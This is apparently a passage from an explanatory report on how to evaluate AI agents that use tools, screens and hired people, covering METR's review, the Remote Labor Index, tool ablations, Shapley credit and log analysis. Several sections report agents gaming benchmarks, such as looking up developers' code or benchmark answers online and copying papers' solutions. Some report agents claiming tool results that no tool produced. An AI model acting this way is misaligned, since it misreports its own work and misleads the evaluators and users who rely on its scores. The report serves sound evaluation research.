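Only nine agents failed because they chose the wrong place or control on the screen, but perception may have played a larger part than that number suggests. The most common single problem, found in 29.5% of the failures, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page showed "No Results". It may have misread the screenshots, or read them correctly and ignored them. Dong and colleagues classify both as feedback problems.

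That study looked only at failures, so it can't show how many passes were undeserved. In August 2025, METR compared passing tests with producing usable work, using software tasks instead of desktop tasks. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real jobs from two large open-source projects. In 38% of its runs, it passed the tests that the projects' developers had written. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and found that the projects could not have accepted any of them without further work.

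All four submissions that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. The original developers took 1.3 hours per job on average, so the agent's work might still have saved them time even though none of it was ready to use. METR calls the estimates very rough. The sample is tiny, the projects have unusually high standards, and the model is now old.

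METR also excluded several runs in which the agent had found the developers' finished code on the web. In those runs, a pass would have been evidence that the agent could search, not that it could write the program.

### Freelance work with pictures and sound

One way to avoid brittle checkers is to have people judge the finished work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that does this. Scale Labs, one of the two organisations behind it, describes the design on its page *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The researchers collected 550 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork and kept 240, including architectural drawings, 3D models, animations and audio work. They left out jobs that require physical labour or conversation with a client. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

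Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

No client takes part, so trained evaluators have to imagine what one would accept. A real client might accept slightly worse work for a much lower price. Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. But only about 2.5% of the work passes, and two evaluators who each passed that share at random would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). Agreement on work that had a fair chance of passing would be more informative.

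At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported these rates:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |

The conditions had changed too. The budget per project was $30 at launch, compared with $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models. The newer agents could also work for up to 24 hours in over 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised their work before they handed it in. The increase therefore reflects both better models and better support, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

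It is also hard to tell which failures were perceptual. Scale Labs sorted the failures at launch into poor quality (45.6%), incomplete work (35.7%), faulty files (17.6%) and inconsistencies (14.8%), with some projects counted in more than one category. The inconsistencies include houses whose design changed from one 3D view to the next. The agent may have failed to see the difference, seen it but been unable to fix it, or never compared the views. "Childlike" drawings, which Scale Labs counts under poor quality, raise the same doubt.

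The clearest candidates for abilities that agents lack involve sound and movement. The Center for AI Safety lists transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game among the jobs that agents still can't do, though a skilled person does them quickly. Agents had some early success with other audio work, such as separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, but existing software can do that without the agent hearing anything. These successes are therefore weak evidence that agents can hear, and the failures at transcription only suggest that they can't.

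Judging the work can also require perception. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge who looked only at the picture would have missed the substitution. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did, so it may be useful for comparing them.

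The projects also test the idea that longer tasks fail more often because they contain more steps. On OSWorld 2.0, the full completion rate fell towards zero on the longest tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours a professional needed increased. Human hours are a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes there, since a digital painting that would take a person all day can take a model minutes.

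### What each kind of test predicts

An end-to-end score is an average over a particular mix of tasks:

score = sum of (share of each kind of task × success rate on that kind)

In slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Hernández-Orallo points out that such an average is a useful prediction only if the mix of tasks and the conditions stay the same, which he says is "almost never the case".

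Agents A and B show what can go wrong. They tied at 65% when 45% of the tasks had a route through code. An insurer whose old software allows scripts for only 10% of its tasks should expect

0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 40% = 45.5%

from A, and still 65% from B. A bank that blocks scripts altogether should expect about 40% from A, if A is no better at using the screen for the other tasks. The tied scores would have misled both companies, while a separate test of screen skill would have warned them. *Just aware enough* (2026) gives a similar reason for testing abilities. Evidence about them helps people predict how a system will behave outside controlled conditions or when things go wrong.

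A high score on a skill test does not guarantee that an agent will finish the whole task. The agents tested on OSWorld 2.0 were competent at individual actions but left four-fifths of the tasks unfinished. A low score is more useful, as a warning that the agent may fail, if the agent cannot work around the missing skill.

A small business that will use an agent with the tested tools on similar work should therefore care most about full completion. If an employee will check and finish the work, a partial score or METR's estimate of repair time is more useful. The agent's developer needs tests of separate skills, because the developer can't tell from a completion rate of 20.6% whether to work on vision, memory or checking. The bank needs both kinds of test. It can use a screen-only test to rule out agents like A, then try the remaining ones on its own work with scripts blocked.

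## How can an evaluator tell what the tools and people contributed?

In an ablation, an evaluator removes one part of a system, repeats the test and compares the results. Blocking scripts to see how an agent performs without them is one example. Ablation can also show what an object detector or a hired worker adds to a score on a picture benchmark. The comparison needs care, because an agent may call a tool on items it would have got right anyway, and it may behave oddly once the tool is gone.

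### Two agents with and without their tools

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents that take images directly and can also write code to crop, enlarge or measure them. In one example, the agent had to say what a glove in a photograph of street food was made of. It wrote code that only displayed the original photograph again, then answered. A model without tools got the question right at the first attempt.

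The researchers tested each agent on 15 benchmarks of photographs, text in images, charts and illustrated mathematics problems, once with its usual tools and once with instructions that forbade it to write code. They also trained a separate model, the Pure-Text Reasoner, on data from DeepEyesV2's training set with the tool calls removed. This model sees the images but reasons only in text.

Most of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools (93.2%) were also solved by at least one of the two tool-free systems, as were 96.0% of those that Thyme solved with tools. The tools didn't consistently raise total scores, nor did they shorten DeepEyesV2's responses, which averaged 445 tokens per problem with tools and 413 without.

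Counting a problem as solved without tools if either of two systems solves it gives the tool-free side two chances. The study's counts for each benchmark imply that DeepEyesV2, with its tools forbidden, solved about 85% of the problems it had solved with them. The equivalent figure for Thyme is about 91%, but this is weak evidence about tools because Thyme rarely used them. In the run with tools, it solved about 16,900 problems but called a tool on only 804, including any it failed to solve, so at least 95% of the problems it solved involved no tool call. DeepEyesV2's results are more informative because it called a tool on nearly every problem.

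The overlap also varied by benchmark. Only 0.7% of DeepEyesV2's successes on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, were on problems that neither tool-free system solved, compared with 25.7% on the mathematics benchmark MathVision. Tools may have helped more with the mathematics, but chance may also explain some of the difference, because DeepEyesV2 got only 28% of MathVision right and lucky answers on such hard problems often aren't repeated in another run.

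Both agents use small open vision models, so a cropping tool mostly gives them a closer look at a picture they already have. A text-only agent gets information about the picture only through its object detector. If an evaluator removes the detector, the agent has to answer without any information about the picture, and the overlap would consist of items it can answer from the wording or by luck. The 93.2% figure therefore doesn't carry over to agents like the dog-counting ones.

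### What a tool call can do to an answer

Guo and colleagues sort tool calls into four possible outcomes by comparing each answer with the same agent's answer when tools were forbidden. The percentages cover only the problems on which the agent called a tool.

| Tools forbidden | Tools allowed | Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correctness kept | 52.3% | 71.3% |
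| Wrong | Wrong | Failure left | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Wrong | Right | Error repaired | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right | Wrong | Error introduced | 9.4% | 4.0% |

The change in accuracy equals the errors repaired minus the errors introduced. For DeepEyesV2 that is 9.3 − 9.4, or −0.1 points. Almost one answer in five changed between right and wrong, but someone who saw only the accuracy might conclude that the tools had no effect.

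Chance probably accounts for some of those changes. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) reports that across two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini, about 15% of tasks ended correctly in one run but not the other, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. That was a different model on different tasks, so it doesn't show how much DeepEyesV2 varies. An evaluator can measure that by running DeepEyesV2 twice under the same condition and counting how many answers change.

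An agent can also use information from a tool when it could have solved the problem without it. Guo and colleagues had another AI model pick out the runs in which a tool returned something new and correct that the agent then used. With tools forbidden, DeepEyesV2 still solved 59.7% of those problems and Thyme 79.4%.

### Keeping only the call or only its result

The researchers also edited finished runs to see which part of a tool call affected the answer. In one version they kept the agent's code but replaced the result with an empty placeholder. In the other they kept the result and deleted the code. The agent then gave its final answer from the edited record. DeepEyesV2 scored as follows on a chart benchmark and a mathematics benchmark.

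| Benchmark | Call and result | Call only | Result only | Tools forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 88.1% | 87.1% | 80.2% | 83.3% |
| MathVerse | 52.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 48.6% |

DeepEyesV2 scored nearly as well on charts when it couldn't see its code's output. Guo and colleagues infer that the agents have learned how to call tools more reliably than they have learned when a result should change the answer. But the code itself may contain useful information. If an agent reads 14 and 23 off a chart and types them into a subtraction, it can probably do the subtraction without running the code. The low scores when the agent saw only the results are also hard to interpret, because it had presumably never seen a result without a call during training.

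The same edit would be a useful check on a text-only agent that uses an object detector. Its score should collapse when the detector's output is blank. If it doesn't, the agent is getting its answers from somewhere else, such as the wording of the questions.

### A procedure for assisted benchmarks

An evaluator who wants to separate the contributions of the model, its tools and hired people can proceed as follows.

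1. **State the claim.** Before the run, write down whether it concerns the model, the model with its tools, or an agent that can also pay people.
2. **Run the blind control.** Remove the pictures or recordings from everything the agent can reach, including its tools and workers.
3. **Vary tools and human help separately.** Test the model alone, with tools, with people and with both, using the same items and instructions that differ as little as possible.
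4. **Compare the conditions item by item.** Count the errors that each kind of help repairs and introduces.
5. **Read the logs.** Find out where the information in the answers came from.
6. **Report the cost and time of every condition.**

An agent can reach people only through software, so an evaluator has to plan how to vary help from tools and help from people separately. An agent tested with help from people alone still needs a messaging tool, but one that can only pass on a picture. When testing tools alone, the evaluator has to block every route to a person, including public forums.

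Suppose we test a native multimodal model on a benchmark of 100 pictures in these four conditions. Workers charge 50 cents per picture, and the rest of the cost is for computing.

| Condition | Correct answers | Pictures sent to a worker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40 | 0 | $2 |
| With tools | 70 | 0 | $5 |
| With human help | 85 | 60 | $32 |
| With both | 90 | 30 | $20 |

The item-by-item comparison might show that adding tools to the model alone repaired 32 errors and introduced two, for a net gain of 30. That split is too lopsided to be luck. The effect of adding tools to human help is less certain. Suppose they repaired eight errors and introduced three. If the tools made no difference, each of those 11 items would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least that uneven would happen 23% of the time. This calculation, called McNemar's test,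 ignores the items that didn't change. With this result, 100 pictures are too few to establish that the tools added any correct answers once people were available.

The tools did cut the bill from $32 to $20, though, because the agent sent 30 pictures to workers instead of 60. The report should therefore give the cost and waiting time for each condition.

### Dividing the credit

The agent with tools and human help got 50 more items right than the model alone. How much of that gain the evaluator credits to the tools depends on whether the evaluator adds the tools or the human help first.

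| Order | Credit to tools | Credit to people |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, then people | 70 − 40 = 30 | 90 − 70 = 20 |
| People, then tools | 90 − 85 = 5 | 85 − 40 = 45 |
| Average | 17.5 | 32.5 |

These averages are called Shapley values, after a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. They always add up to the whole gain, which here is 50.

The total of 90 doesn't show any of this. Another agent might score 80 alone, 88 with tools, 84 with people and 90 with both. Its Shapley values would be 7 for tools and 3 for people. The two agents would tie on a leaderboard, although the second model gets twice as many pictures right by itself as the first.

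The order matters because the two kinds of help overlap. In the original example, tools alone add 30 correct answers and people alone add 45, but together they add only 50, which is 25 less than the sum. Either tools or people could have supplied those 25. The Shapley value subtracts half of this overlap from each total, so tools get 30 − 12.5 = 17.5 and people get 45 − 12.5 = 32.5.

Splitting the overlap equally is a convention that isn't always useful. A company that already has the tools and is deciding whether to pay for workers should look at the 20 extra correct answers the workers would add, rather than the 32.5 that the equal split credits to them.

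The averages also can't show what kind of help the agent received. A calculator that fixes 17 sums gets the same credit as a detector that finds 17 dogs, and a worker who explains an ambiguous question gets the same credit as one who looks at the picture. The averages don't give the model a share of the credit either, because it is present in every condition. To find out whether the model adds anything to the agent's score of 85 with human help, the evaluator needs to compare that score with the forwarding script's, which sends every picture to the same workers.

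The number of combinations to run also doubles with each added kind of help. An evaluator who wants to credit the detector, a text reader and people separately has to run eight combinations. With ten kinds of help, there are 1,024.

### What the logs add

An evaluator can use ablation to test whether a score depends on a tool or a person, and read the logs to see how. Suppose a benchmark question asks how many objects are in a picture, and the agent answers six. The evaluator can check where "six" first appears in the log. If it is in the output of an object detector or in a message from a human worker, that tool or person probably did the counting. If the model had already settled on six before it called a tool or a worker, the later calls only confirmed its answer.

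In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can't be trusted unless someone reads the agents' logs. They collected cases in which agents found a benchmark's answers on the web, or reproduced a scientific figure by reading a text file instead of running the analysis. Logs can also explain undeserved failures. On some benchmarks, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks.

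They recommend deciding what to test with the logs before reading them. The evaluator then checks that the logs contain everything needed, including the agent's instructions and how the grader marked the answer. If an AI model labels the logs, people should check a sample of its labels, preferably on logs that nobody used to write the labelling rules. Finally, the evaluator compares how often the behaviour occurs in passes and in failures. For example, if agents had looked up answers almost only in runs they failed, the lookups would have inflated the score only slightly.

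Comparing items where the agent had human help with items where it didn't can mislead. An agent may contact a worker mainly about the hardest pictures, so it could fail more often on the items where it had help, even if the help was useful. Kirgis and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions without an experiment, and running the same items with and without the worker is such an experiment.

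Their own case study is a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline customers. They read logs from 13 models and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as ambiguous instructions or database errors. They measured how often a model would succeed at a task five times out of five. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%, which they describe as ability that the benchmark had hidden. The two averages imply that the models averaged only 1.6% on the faulty half (0.5 × 40.0 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 20.8), and removing any half with such a low success rate would nearly double the score. Since the researchers started from tasks that agents rarely passed, they might have removed some that were merely hard, although they checked each one by hand. But if the faults are real, the original score counted mistakes in the test as failures by the agents.

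Logs can also help evaluators predict whether an agent would still succeed if its surroundings changed slightly. Kirgis and colleagues make this point in response to people who think that only the result matters. For example, an agent that gets the number of dogs in a photograph from the caption will be no help with photographs that have no caption.

Logs don't fully capture what happens outside the harness. If an agent sends a picture to an outside service, the log contains the request and the reply, but it may not show whether a program or a person produced the reply. If a model that processes images natively examines the picture itself, the log has no separate entry for that step.

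### Reports of tools that never ran

An agent may write that "the detector found six dogs" when no detector ran. If there happen to be six dogs, the agent passes, and an evaluator who relies on its written answer will credit the detector.

Gurram measured how often 13 models fabricated actions or results when given simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. A rule flagged a run if the final answer reported an action or result that required a tool, but no tool had returned anything. The rule flagged between 0% and 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. These rates are lower bounds, because an AI judge that reviewed the runs without a tool call confirmed 96% of the rule's flags but found that it had missed about a third of the fabrications.

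The harness was largely responsible for the runs without tool calls. Models often wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same message, and the harness accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs where a proprietary model called no tools. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of its runs with this harness and in 93.5% with an interface designed for tool calls. The tool-call rates therefore describe particular combinations of model and harness, and most of the models are now old.

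Ordinary marking can miss the problem completely. A scoring rule that looked for words from the reference answer gave Gemini-2.0-Flash 63.4%. Gurram replaced it with a program that checked four things in the log:

- whether the right tools ran
- whether they received the right inputs
- whether they left the right state behind, such as a new calendar entry
- whether the values in the answer matched what the tools should have returned

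On the same runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 5.6%.

Gurram also tested how much the answers depended on the tool calls by corrupting one input, for example by changing London to Manchester in a weather request. The same models did the same tasks with and without the corruption, which gave 1,085 pairs of runs. Corruption raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. In 286 pairs only the corrupted run was wrong, and in 47 only the clean run was wrong. When three AI judges marked the same pairs against vague reference texts, the difference in error rates shrank from 22 percentage points to 2.5, so poor marking can hide most of a tool's influence.

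An evaluator could do something similar with pictures by deleting one dog from the detector's list. An agent that then answers "five" is relying on the list, while one that can see the picture itself might notice that the list is missing a dog.

### Shortcuts that no agent has taken yet

Logs show which shortcuts agents have taken, but a benchmark may contain others. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "protocol" to mean everything that connects a task to its score, including the files the agent can reach, the feedback it gets and how its work is marked. The paper calls a protocol valid if an agent can't succeed without the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.

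A shortcut spoils an individual run only if it affects the score, so an answer file that the agent never uses does no harm in that run. But the same file may affect another agent's score.

Suppose each photograph in a benchmark has a hidden caption in its file, such as "six huskies at the start line". This year's agents never look there, and the best of them scores 55%. Next year's agent routinely prints all the information in a file before opening it, so it finds the captions and scores 95%. The higher score would look like a large improvement in machine vision, even though the pictures haven't changed and no agent has broken a rule. This is why Shao and colleagues advise checking a protocol again whenever the tasks, agents, harness or marking change.

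An evaluator can measure how much a shortcut inflates a score by subtracting the score without it from the score with it. In one test of causal reasoning, the order of the variables revealed which ones could cause which. A method that used the order scored 0.639 instead of 0.018, so the shortcut added 0.621. An evaluator can't get the lower score from a log, and has to remove the shortcut and run the test again or find another fair comparison.

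The researchers audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks with the help of an AI judge. The share of runs with a problem that affected the score ranged from 0% to 67.0% across the benchmarks. It was highest on a benchmark of scientific research questions, where agents often found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. These percentages are rough because the judge makes mistakes. In a check on 53 runs that people had labelled, it caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two of the 12 genuine runs. For five of the benchmarks, the researchers had picked out suspicious runs in advance, so the percentages for those five don't show how common the problem is.

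### Checks before the run

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers whether solving a task requires the target ability, whether the marking detects success, and whether the report explains the limits of the result. The checklist isn't specifically about perception, but several items apply to picture benchmarks that allow tools or hired help.

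| Checklist item | What it means for an assisted picture benchmark |
|---|---|
| Isolate agents from the answers | Remove captions and revealing file names, and keep the labels off any site the agent can visit |
| Freeze the environment | Fix the versions of the detector and other tools |
| Show that the tasks can be solved, and investigate odd results | Submit known correct answers to test the marking, and look into hard items that weak agents pass |
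| Make guessing unlikely to succeed | Avoid yes/no questions and counts that are usually "2" |
| State the ability and defend the test as a measure of it | Say whether the ability belongs to the model or to the model with its help |
| Estimate the effect of known flaws | Give the score with and without the faulty items |
| Report uncertainty and simple baselines | Include the blind control and the forwarding script |

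Even an absurd baseline can be revealing. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that did nothing on an earlier version of the airline benchmark, and it passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. It passed because some customers asked for changes that the rules forbid, and the marking for those tasks checked only that nothing had changed.

Freezing the environment prevents another kind of error. Among OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks, changes to live websites had broken 13, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points. Human help is harder to keep constant, since workers get tired, raise their prices or leave. An evaluator could collect several people's answers to every picture in advance and hand them out when an agent asks, so that every agent gets the same help. But a recorded answer stays the same however badly the agent words its request, so a test of delegation still needs live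 workers. The report on such a test should give the dates, the pay and the number of people involved.

### Is it worth the cost?

In the example with 100 pictures, running all four conditions cost $59, compared with $20 for only the condition with both kinds of help. The extra runs could be unaffordable for a large benchmark or an expensive agent. The evaluator can run them on a random sample of the items, but small differences will then be harder to detect. Outside evaluators sometimes pay for such comparisons, as ARC Prize did when it ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses.

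Reading logs costs money too, especially if an AI model has to read millions of words. Kirgis and colleagues argue that it is still cheaper than more testing, because the reader goes through each log only a few times, while an agent rereads its growing history at every step. They also think that reading a few logs closely reveals more than additional runs would.

How much of this is necessary depends on the claim. A developer who claims only that an agent with money and internet access can get the result needs to report just the run with both tools and human help, and how much money and time it took.

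### Is an agent without its tools still the same agent?

An agent that learned to work with tools may do unusually badly when an evaluator takes them away. On TreeBench, a benchmark of detailed photographs, DeepEyesV2 scored 41.5% with tools and 33.1% when its instructions forbade them. A separate model that Guo and colleagues trained without tools scored 42.2%. The 8.4-point drop may therefore reflect DeepEyesV2's habit of relying on tools as much as the tools' value.

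Training a tool-free model for comparison is expensive, and the comparison is still imperfect. Guo and colleagues had the resources to use only 30,000 of the 82,000 examples from the last stage of DeepEyesV2's training, and a different AI model wrote some of the explanations that their model learned from.

An easier check is to remove the tool in several ways. The evaluator can leave it off the list of available tools, or make it return an error, nothing, or the result for a different picture. If the score falls by about the same amount each time, the drop probably doesn't depend on how the tool was removed. If the results differ widely, the evaluator should report the range instead of choosing one.

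Testing the agent without the tool may also reflect real use, because some users, such as a hospital that keeps its scans private, will have to run it that way. If the agent does badly because it has come to depend on the tool, those users will have the same problem.
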